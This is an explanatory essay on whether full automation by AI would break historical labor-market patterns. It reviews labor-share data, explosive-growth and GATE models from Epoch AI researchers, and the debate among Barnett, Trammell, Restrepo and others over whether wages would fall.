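# Epoch AI and Forecasters on Whether Full Automation Would Break Historical Labor-Market Patterns

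## The historical record and the question it leaves open

Full automation is a state in which machines can do all paid work more cheaply than people do it now. No economy has reached it. Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over many tasks, while average wages rose and workers as a group kept a large share of national income. Between 2023 and 2025, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch AI, argued that this pattern may not hold for AI that can do every job. The dispute involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: how much an economy produces, what fraction of that goes to workers, and what a worker earns. In recent US data, the last two have moved in opposite directions.

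### Wages, jobs and labor's share since industrialization

The fear that machines will leave workers without a living is about as old as the factory. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, retold the best-known case in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The economist David Ricardo first welcomed machinery because it would make goods cheap, but around 1820 he came to think it would also put workers out of their jobs and cause political unrest. Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs that mattered in his day. But by Imas's account, the share of Americans of prime working age with a job is now higher than at any time except around 2000.

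Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, grants that average wages rose, living standards improved, and the mass unemployment that many people expected did not become a lasting condition. In the United States, hourly pay after inflation grew at about the same rate as output per hour between 1947 and 1973, according to *Estimating the US labor share*, an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay has since grown more slowly than output per hour, but it is still rising. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that pay rose 1.4% in 2025, while output per hour rose 2.3%.

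The averages don't show how displaced workers fared. American telephone exchanges replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940, and Imas cites research that found the operators moved into worse-paid work, often with too few hours. The reassuring record also covers only the last two hundred years. Barnett points out that for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, wages kept falling back to subsistence because populations grew faster than the productivity of scarce farmland.

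Labor share is the fraction of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. A firm that adds $1 million of value in a year and pays its staff $600,000 of that has a labor share of 60%. Ricardo and later economists expected the economy-wide figure to vary as the supply of machines and land changed, but it hardly did. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability one of the most surprising facts in economic statistics. *Estimating the US labor share* follows the official American series from 1947. The share was 63.6% in early 1972, and by the turn of the century it was only about two percentage points below its 1947 level. Then it fell faster, dropping below 60% for the first time in 2005 and reaching 56.0% at the end of 2011, before partially recovering. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest level in the series. That figure is preliminary, and the Bureau will revise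 it on December 8, 2026.

Part of this fall comes from how the Bureau treats the self-employed, whose income combines pay for work with a return on what they own. The Bureau assumes that their work earns the same hourly pay as employees' work and counts the rest of their income as capital income. Suppose a plumber with her own business makes $150,000 from 2,000 hours of work, while employees average $45 an hour. The Bureau counts $90,000 as labor income and $60,000 as capital income, even though she may own very little equipment. If her earnings rise faster than employees' pay, the measured labor share falls, even if machines have replaced no workers. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin traced about a third of the decline they observed to this assumption.

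DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, object to the whole series. Writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, they subtract depreciation and taxes, which no worker or owner receives as income. Employees' pay was about 69% of the remaining net income in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so they conclude that labor's share has returned to about where it started. That conclusion depends on leaving out the self-employed, whose share of net income shrank from about 18% to 9% as farming declined. Counting their income as labor income makes labor's share fall from roughly 87% to 77%, while counting it as capital income leaves almost no net change. Imas mentions work by Atkinson that finds no fall at all under constant accounting. The claim of a "record low" therefore depends on accounting choices. A drift away from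 labor since the 1970s looks better supported, since it appears in both the official series and DiSalvo and York's own figures.

It is also unclear how much of the decline in labor's share machines caused. *Estimating the US labor share* reports that Karabarbounis and Neiman, using data from more than 50 countries, attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Elsby and his coauthors emphasize imports of labor-intensive inputs. Whatever the cause, the decline has been slow, and American workers still receive more than half of what businesses produce after two centuries of mechanization.

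### Why the record reassures economists, and why Barnett doubts that it transfers

Most economists, as Barnett describes them, conclude that automation usually creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys and raises wages on the whole. This conclusion is more than extrapolation because a mechanism supports it. When a machine makes a good cheaply, the price falls and buyers have money left over to spend on other things, which people have to make. In Ricardo's case, much of the money went to services. People who overlook this effect commit what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed number of jobs. Machines also raise the value of the work they cannot do, since a person with better equipment produces more.

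Imas, who tells the Ricardo story, concludes from it only that prediction is hard, and that it was not obvious in advance that the extra money would go to services rather than more machine-made goods. He does not say that full employment will continue.

The mechanism assumes that new jobs will need people. Barnett doubts this would hold under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every labor task, including physical ones. Earlier machines took over particular tasks within particular industries. A weaver who lost work to the power loom could look for a job that looms could not do, and the growing economy kept producing such jobs. AGI could do the new jobs too, as soon as they appeared. Buyers would still spend their leftover money on new things, but people might not be needed to make them.

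Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch and Stanford, said in Patel's interview with him and Imas that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even when a factory has almost nobody on its floor, people helped build its machines, mine the metals and move the parts. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable.

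If Trammell is right, full automation has never happened, even for a single product, so two hundred years of partial automation are weak evidence about it in either direction. Past predictions that a given machine would leave people nothing to do were wrong, which is some reason to distrust new ones. That gives us reason to doubt that full automation is near, but it has little bearing on what would happen to wages if it came. Barnett's point, taken alone, removes a reason for reassurance but doesn't show that wages would fall. For that he needs a further argument about inputs, such as land, that investment cannot multiply.

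### Who makes the argument, and from where

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to Dyos (2025) in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*. He was its associate director, and Erdil and Barnett were researchers there. The 2023 paper on growth, the 2025 GATE model and Barnett's January 24, 2025 article on wages all date from that time. On April 17, 2025, the three men launched a company called Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said it would produce the training data and tests needed to automate the whole economy. They measured the market by the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year. Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay about another month.

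Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories. A model attempts a task there, such as fixing a bug, and its grade serves as a training signal. The company therefore gains if laboratories and investors believe that full automation is feasible and worth pursuing quickly. Patel, whose interview with Imas and Trammell supplies some of the evidence above, has invested in Mechanize.

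By October 2025 the founders were writing about wages under the company's name. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, through investments and government transfers. They want full automation as soon as possible. The commercial interest bears more on the optimistic part of that forecast than on the pessimistic part, since a prediction of collapsing wages is poor advertising. In April Besiroglu had told the news site TechCrunch the apparent opposite, that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles AI cannot perform. The two statements are compatible only because the April one describes an economy that still has such roles and so is not fully automated.

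Epoch was still introducing Trammell as a Stanford economist in October 2025. Patel introduced him as its head of economics in June 2026, though his staff page, Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*, lists him as a senior researcher. He is less committed than Barnett to any one outcome for wages. There is no single Epoch view on these questions, only views that individuals held at particular dates, some before they had a company to promote and some after.

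### The terms of the argument

Most of the disagreement depends on a few concepts from the theory of production, which a parcel warehouse can illustrate. The warehouse's capital is its equipment, such as shelves, conveyor belts, computers and robots. Capital in this sense does not include money in the firm's bank account.

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If ten packers ship 1,000 parcels a day and eleven ship 1,060, the marginal product is 60 parcels. In a competitive market the wage equals the value of those 60 parcels, because a firm that offered less would lose the packer to a rival. Employers often have some power to pay less, but Trammell notes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that this makes no essential difference as long as the wage stays within some fraction of the marginal product.

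Capital and labor are gross complements if, with labor fixed, more capital can raise output only up to a ceiling. If every conveyor belt needs a packer, for example, ten packers can serve only so many belts, and another hundred belts would add almost nothing. Trammell thinks the present economy as a whole works this way, which is why long-run growth has needed more workers or more productive ones. Capital and labor are gross substitutes if there is no such ceiling. If robots can pack, each additional robot ships more parcels, whether the building has ten people or none. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes if one robot always replaces the same number of packers, say two, however many robots and packers there are. Gross substitutes need not be perfect, since people might still make the robots somewhat more productive. Whether they would matters a great deal for wages.

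Returns to scale describe what happens to output when all the inputs that investment can multiply grow in the same proportion. In the warehouse, with as many robots as the owner cares to buy, those inputs include the work that packers do. Double the workforce and the equipment, and if twice as many parcels go out, returns are constant. If the loading dock cannot grow and trucks have to queue, fewer than twice as many go out, and returns are decreasing. They are increasing if the bigger warehouse lets people specialize and more than twice as many leave. For a whole economy Barnett writes output as

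Y = A × L^a × K^b

where L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fixed positive numbers. If a and b add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output. If they add up to 0.9, doubling both multiplies output by about 1.87. The usual case for constant returns is a thought experiment: a second Earth, identical to this one, would double world output. The trouble is that it would also double the land, which investment cannot do.

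Under Trammell's definition, full automation means that robots could do every paid job, including running warehouses, building more robots and mining the metal for them, for less than people now earn for the same work. Because the definition uses present wages, it leaves open what people would earn after full automation and whether they would still work.

### From labor share to wages

Output, labor share and wages are tied together by arithmetic. Labor share times output is the total that workers receive, and dividing by the number of workers gives the average:

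average wage = labor share × output per worker

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, build their analysis on this relation, and estimate that the falling share has on balance helped American wages. A fall in labor's share lowers the average wage only if output per worker fails to grow enough to make up for it. Take an economy that starts with a labor share of 60% and output of 100 per worker:

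| Labor share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 6% | 500 | 30 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 |
| 0.6% | 2,000 | 12 |

If labor's share of income falls from 60% to 6%, a tenfold rise in output per worker leaves the wage unchanged, and a twentyfold rise doubles it. With initial output of 100 per worker, the twentyfold rise increases non-labor income from 40 to 1,880 per worker, a 47-fold increase. Workers who owned no capital would be far poorer relative to those who did, even though their wages had doubled.

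American data already show a mild version of this. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Some of the gap is a measurement artifact, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses different price indexes for pay and output. That difference explained nearly all of the gap before 2000, and the falling labor share has explained more of it since then.

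The relation holds for averages, and only for people who have work. If most people stopped working, the average wage of those who remained would be a poor measure of how everyone else lived. The relation also does not predict how far either term will move. According to Trammell, almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labor's share. Which effect is larger depends on assumptions that, in his experience, people with strong opinions about wages do not always notice they are making.

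## Why AI workers could change growth and labor's share

An economy that saves more can buy more machines but not more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to do most or all human work would remove this limit, and that growth could then become explosive. They define explosive growth as world output rising within a year to more than 30% above its previous peak, which is about ten times the usual pace. They measure from the peak so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. One of their three arguments relies on AI speeding up research, another relies only on AI workers being cheap, and the third applies even if people keep some of the work.

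### When investment can add workers

Research-based theories of growth treat technology as something an economy produces. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is technology and K is everything that investment can multiply, which after full automation includes AI workers. The exponent β gives the returns to scale on those inputs. Technology grows with research spending I:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ × A^(−φ)

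A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Over the long run, technology rises in proportion to research spending raised to the power λ/φ, and growth keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. If β is 1, doubling every input makes output about 2.5 times as large. Reinvesting the surplus in machines, AI workers and research makes the next doubling come sooner. Growth accelerates if β exceeds 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the physical inputs multiplies output by 1.6, better technology raises that to 2, and growth stays steady.

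Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Some limit would prevent this, and the dispute is over whether it would take effect before growth reaches 30%.

The theory fits some of the historical record. Growth sped up over the centuries while more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. It stopped speeding up in the 20th century, when population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu call this moderately strong evidence but say institutions may explain the record better.

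### What an AI worker costs

In their next argument, they leave out research and assume that technology does not change, returns to scale are constant, and savings are invested in AI workers and other equipment. The growth rate of the workforce then depends on the price of an AI worker.

To estimate that price, Erdil and Besiroglu started from Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. They assumed AI software as efficient as the brain and hardware that delivers 2 × 10^18 calculations per dollar per year. Dividing one by the other gives $15,000 per AI worker. With American figures for output, employment and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if

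cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves. At $15,000, s must be at least 20%. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

The 20% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. At Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. The formula also leaves out depreciation, although the hardware figure is based on chips that last three years. With depreciation of around 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu put the required savings rate at 40%.

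There also appears to be a unit error. Their example chip costs $60,000 including electricity, and at the stated rate of use it performs about 2.5 × 10^18 calculations per dollar over its whole life, not each year. That makes $15,000 closer to a yearly cost than a purchase price. The purchase price would be about $38,000, which would require a savings rate of about 38% even before depreciation. The global savings rate is about 27%, according to the World Bank.

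Robots and a surge in demand for chips would raise the cost. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and software might become more efficient than the brain. They did not strongly endorse their estimate.

Their figures are three years old, and AI prices have changed a great deal since. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, while the price buyers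 paid per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models use more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for, which offset the lower price per token. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker cares about the cost of finished work, so Roodman's 13-fold figure can't be applied directly to the $15,000.

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The frontier-model range equals about 1–5% of the world's labor force of 3.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. It also reports a November test of six models, including Claude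 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work tasks, in which none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The supply of agents is already growing much faster than the argument requires, but agents that can replace people in all kinds of work are still missing.

### A one-time surge

Suppose robots make cars for almost nothing while a haircut still takes a barber half an hour. People only want so many cars, so more of their spending goes to haircuts, and further progress in car making does little for the economy as a whole. This is the Baumol effect, in which unautomated tasks hold back growth and absorb a rising share of spending.

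Erdil and Besiroglu's last argument accepts this effect and asks how much automation could still add. Let h be the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and let ρ measure how well tasks substitute for one another, with more negative values meaning worse substitutes. If AI work becomes almost unlimited everywhere else, and the resources it frees move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

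h^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With h at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. If that takes ten years, output grows 58% a year, after which growth could return to normal. If it takes twenty years, growth is 26% a year, just short of explosive. With h at 25% and ρ at −2, output rises only eightfold, which would have to happen in under eight years for growth to be explosive.

They rightly consider this argument less robust than their others. It does not establish how large h would be or how quickly automation would happen. Their range for ρ, from −1.2 to −0.14, comes from studies of how capital substitutes for labor in the American economy, not how well one task substitutes for another.

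### Objections and odds

Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely" (10–33% on their scale) and four as "very unlikely" (1–10%).

Regulation is among the more serious objections. Training advanced AI takes large, visible computing facilities, which governments could restrict. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military rewards would tempt governments to defect, and that better algorithms would make training cheaper and harder to police. They cite Britain's attempt to stop industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smuggling defeated the ban, and Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules on its use, such as requiring a human doctor to sign off on treatment.

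Scarce inputs such as land and energy could also limit output. They first put the chance of this at roughly 40%, based on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in the past, then lower it after looking at particular resources. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. They calculate that this leaves room for explosive growth even without gains in efficiency, if full automation arrives within about 20 years.

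Perhaps the most natural objection is that automation may be slow, since robots may lag far behind software. If the transition took 80 years, even a 10,000-fold rise in output would mean growth of only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that 30–40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. They add that the last tasks automated would bring the largest gains, because each one removes a remaining bottleneck. This reply holds only if automation reaches those last tasks.

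In their introduction, they put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" this century at "about even", but in their discussion section they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" if near-complete automation happens. The second claim is weaker because it assumes the automation happens. Both can be true only because "about as likely as not" covers anything from 33% to 66% on their scale. Epoch AI's plain-language summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, concludes with odds of "perhaps slightly better than even".

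If the nine objections were independent, their ratings would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections overlap, since AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. An estimate of even odds depends fairly heavily on that overlap.

### GATE: from investment to automation and back

The 2023 arguments treat the arrival of capable AI as given. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates an economy that funds AI development from its own output. The simulation starts with world output of $110 trillion, and each year an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and algorithms.

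Hardware and research determine the supply of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The planner uses some of it to train AI, and larger training runs raise the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The planner uses the rest to run AI workers on those tasks. Their work raises output, which pays for more compute the following year.

The production function is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

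T is the combined input from all labor tasks, K is ordinary capital, and F is a fixed input such as land. Technology, A, stays constant. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so the fixed input has no effect on output. This default favors growth, but it leaves out the kind of input that Barnett's argument about wages depends on.

The task input is

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where T_i is the number of workers on task i, human and AI together if AI can do the task, and human only if it cannot. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes tasks complements. It is roughly the midpoint of the capital–labor estimates behind the 2023 paper, so the same doubt applies.

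Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated about 50–70%. They then add three frictions, assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot switch tasks. With these frictions, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, similar to the fastest years of the East Asian economies, and became explosive around full automation.

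Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are "overrated", but the equations still include the bottleneck. With 30% of tasks automated, even unlimited AI workers could raise output by only about 80% on the existing capital stock. Growth above 20% at that stage depends on enormous investment bringing the economy close to this ceiling within a few years, while further automation keeps raising it.

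The simulation fits the world worst on AI investment. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers and equipment was 1.4% of American output in early 2026. Potlogea and Ho think the gap is partly a sign that the world invests too little, but concede that investors may be considering something the model leaves out. They also reject the model's default growth rate of 23% for 2027 as "far too aggressive to be plausible".

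Epoch AI says the model's outputs are not meant as its forecasts and recommends using the model for qualitative patterns. Some of the model's omissions make growth too slow, above all the lack of any technological progress outside AI, while others make it too fast. The launch post, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that software AI in the model replaces people in every task without needing robots.

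Two further limits of GATE matter more for the labor market. Its list of tasks is fixed, so the new jobs that historically absorbed displaced workers cannot appear, and enough compute eventually automates every task. Full automation is therefore an assumption of GATE, not a finding. GATE also has no wages or prices.

### How a stable labor share could collapse

GATE's task equation can still show what automation might do to labor's share, with one addition: that workers, human and AI, earn their marginal product. The calculation that follows is not Epoch's. It assumes that displaced people spread evenly over the remaining tasks, as they do in GATE's default setting, and that AI workers spread evenly over the automated ones. If h is again the fraction of tasks left to people and n is the number of AI workers per person, the human share of task income is

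h^1.65 / (h^1.65 + (1−h)^1.65 × n^(−0.65))

| Tasks automated | AI workers per person | Human share of task income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 71% |
| 80% | 130 | 71% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 11% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The formula does not apply to the last row, because people no longer have tasks of their own. In that row, they supply one of every 1,001 workers and receive 1/1,001 of task income. Under GATE's defaults, capital receives 35% of output and task income is the other 65%, so a 70% share of task income is a labor share of about 46%.

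With 90% of tasks automated, people earn a far larger share of income when there are 1,000 AI workers per person than when there are ten. Doubling the AI workers on automated tasks lowers the price of their work by about 68% relative to human work, so relative spending on it falls by 36% even though there is twice as much of it. A larger share of spending then goes to the tasks only people can do, so the Baumol effect now works in labor's favor.

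Automation therefore lowers labor's share when it takes over another task and raises it when it does more of the tasks already automated. In the first three rows, these effects roughly cancel as automation rises from half of all tasks to nine-tenths. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the Baumol effect in this way to explain how shares could stay stable while automation continued. On this reading, labor's share has long been stable because opposing forces balanced, and that balance is not guaranteed to last.

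Full automation removes one of the forces, because spending can no longer shift toward work that only people can do. Each additional AI worker then reduces the human share. The economist Pascual Restrepo has proved that labor's share tends to zero in his model of an economy with AGI.

Labor's share could begin to fall well before the last task is automated. Keeping it at 70% with 99% of tasks automated would take about 440,000 AI workers per person. But if the AI workforce grew quickly enough relative to the spread of automation, labor's share could look normal until very late in the process.

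## Whether wages would fall

Barnett concluded in January 2025 that AGI could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. GATE cannot show whether wages would fall because it does not model them, and a labor share near zero is not enough to determine what a worker earns.

### Barnett's argument

In Barnett's production function, Y = A × L^a × K^b, the wage (labor's marginal product) is

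wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

More capital or better technology raises the wage, and more labor lowers it. Earlier machines count as capital (K) because they are tools that make people more productive. Barnett counts AGI as labor (L) because it does the worker's job. On that view, adding a billion AGIs would affect wages much as adding a billion workers without tools would.

The size of the effect depends on what else grows. The example below uses illustrative numbers, not Barnett's, and gives labor an exponent of 0.6. With fixed land, capital has an exponent of 0.3 and land has an exponent of 0.1. With constant returns, capital has an exponent of 0.4 and land is left out.

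| What grows | Wage with fixed land | Wage with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Labor 100-fold | −84% | −84% |
| Labor and capital 10-fold | −21% | No change |
| Labor and capital 1,000-fold | −50% | No change |

The top row shows Barnett's near-term worry. AGIs can multiply as fast as computer hardware, and the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. But doubling the American railroad network would require lengthy planning and permitting. If factories and railroads lag behind, each additional worker has less to work with. Barnett concedes this version is imprecise, because AGIs would also build factories and do research.

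In his long-run argument, Barnett assumes that capital keeps pace, but wages still fall if some essential input, such as land or energy, cannot grow through investment. In the tenfold case, a 26% improvement in technology would offset the fall. Barnett expects innovation to keep offsetting it for many years, even after AGI is widely used, just as innovation outpaced population growth after the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks physical limits must eventually stop this. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

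In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because workers die and labor becomes scarcer. AGIs would remove this floor on wages, because owners could keep adding them as long as each one earned its running cost. Barnett expects that cost to come down to the cost of energy, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person. Computers could also take up land that now grows food, so AGIs might raise food prices while lowering human wages.

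Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These guesses allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGIs with management and government. As worded, they also allow for the chance that AGI has not arrived by those dates, so his odds if it has arrived must be at least as high.

The formula supports a long-run decline in wages more readily than a long-run crash. If land is fixed, labor and capital would both have to grow about ten-trillion-fold to push a wage from twenty times subsistence down to subsistence. If labor grew alone, an 1,800-fold rise would be enough. A crash by 2045 therefore depends on factories lagging far behind computers. The long-run forecast holds only if land and energy take much more than a tenth of income. They might, because the formula only assumes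 that their share stays constant, and owners of a scarce input with no substitute could charge more and more for it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI were better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than someone else would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a unit of compute that could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor would produce $200 in the same appointment. It pays to use the compute for engineering and let the person see the patient.

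Barnett answers that the principle of comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a livable wage. In Smith's example, the human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so she cannot earn more than that for it, and the principle would still hold if the appointment were worth $2. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection, arguing that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of current wages.

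Smith's position is more conditional than his title suggests. He thinks wages could hold up if something limits AI without limiting people, such as the cost of chip factories, which has doubled about every four years. If AI and people compete for the same energy and land, he accepts that people could lose, as horses did when motor vehicles made stables and grooms a poor use of money. He therefore favors limits on how much land and energy data centers can use. Barnett has a similar worry, and the two disagree mainly about whether chips or natural resources would be the tighter limit on AI.

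### When theory predicts a rise instead

Two weeks after Barnett's article, Trammell published *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He assumes that capital becomes plentiful and that technology which specifically augments labor stands still. The direction of wages then depends on returns to scale and on whether machines still complement people at all:

| Returns to scale | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
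|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Ambiguous | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Ambiguous |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run argument occupies the one cell where wages clearly fall. A little complementarity can reverse the result. One of Trammell's examples is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where A and B are the technology that augments capital and labor. Machines can produce everything here without people, but people still help. Keep effective labor, BL, at one unit and raise effective capital, AK, from 1 to 100. The wage rises from 2 to 11 while labor's share falls from 50% to 9%.

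When people ask who would hire them if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, they often have in mind the case of constant returns and perfect substitutes. Trammell answers that the kilowatt-hour would become more valuable because it could now do a person's work. The power plant's owner would gain without the worker necessarily losing. Adding robots would be like adding people, which leaves wages unchanged if equipment grows in proportion.

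Whether the equipment keeps up depends on the price of robots. Suppose capital receives a third of output and each worker uses $100,000 of equipment. Owners divide their money between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. In Trammell's formula, equipment per worker and wages stay the same if robots cost $200,000 each. If robots cost $50,000, owners buy so many that each worker, human or robot, has only $25,000 of equipment, and wages fall by 37%. If equipment also becomes ten times cheaper, that $25,000 buys what $250,000 used to, and wages end up 36% above their original level.

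In this example, $200,000 is also the price at which using a robot costs as much as employing a person does now. Full automation, by definition, requires robots to cost less than that, so it lowers wages here unless the price of ordinary equipment also falls far enough.

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can collapse even without a fixed input. In their model, AI automates tasks in order of difficulty. Wages rise while machines are plentiful and human-only tasks are common, then fall when too few of those tasks remain to keep labor scarce. If automation takes 20 years, wages collapse shortly before it is complete. Their parameters imply a 64% drop, from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5. If automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates most tasks but some are hard to automate, and wages begin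 to recover around year nine as capital accumulates.

Trammell accepts that wages would stagnate in such a world but calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of their level misguided. He says they fit a production function to today's economy, then adjust one parameter until machines perfectly replace people while holding another fixed. He argues that nothing justifies holding the second parameter fixed and that other choices could give any wage. The task model shows how much such assumptions matter. Wages in it settle at 0.5, which is also what people would earn if machines could do nothing. In Trammell's own example, robots work alongside ordinary equipment, and people still use that equipment too.

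Trammell also showed that wages can fall under constant returns even when machines complement people. For example, people with tractors might run some farms while robots run others alone, and both kinds of farm need steel. As the robot farms improve, owners move steel to them until people keep only the tools they need most. With an exponent of one third on capital, a tenfold improvement in robot-only production cuts the wage by 68%. To prevent a fall, technology that makes people more productive would have to improve at least half as fast as robot-only production. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a similar condition: labor income can survive near full automation if technology augments people enough or capital grows enough.

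Automation could lower almost everyone's wage even while the average wage rises. This could happen if some people's skills complement machines, others' do not, and nobody can move from one group to the other.

Trammell is skeptical of Barnett's central premise for the near term. Natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, so he considers them a weak constraint and constant returns a reasonable approximation, as long as the economy stays close to current conditions. That condition would not hold in a world with a thousand robots per person.

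Barnett replied in the comments that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own. He found the conditions for wages below subsistence fairly plausible, and thought Trammell either found them less likely or had suspended judgment for the sake of the post. But Trammell, who apparently wrote the next reply, said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett about wages on balance, because capital could move to robot-only production.

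### Restrepo's case that workers gain

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages but an equally bleak one about labor's share. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

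AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, though people may do some of that work too. The argument from comparative advantage fails here because any essential task without AI would hold back everything else as compute multiplied, so sooner or later compute would go to that task as well. Wages for the work would then equal the value of what the compute needed to replace a worker could produce elsewhere. If replacing an accountant takes compute that could otherwise produce $80,000 of goods a year, the accountant earns $80,000. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise AI would take over those jobs too.

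In this basic model, total wages stop growing while output grows with compute, so labor's share of output tends to zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. Even on his highest figure for the human brain's computing power, all the brains alive today would supply less than one part in 10^26 of that.

To prove that workers gain as a group, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AGI and producing as people did before. Under constant returns, they would earn their old wages there. A competitive economy already puts them where they produce most, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

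But this proof compares wages with those in an economy with no compute at all. Korinek and Suh's baseline model meets the same condition, since wages end where they would have been without machines, yet workers still lose almost two-thirds of their initial earnings. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, similarly doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. In Restrepo's own account of the transition, if compute is plentiful and progress is limited by algorithms, the wage for a skill drops immediately when the last task it is good for is automated.

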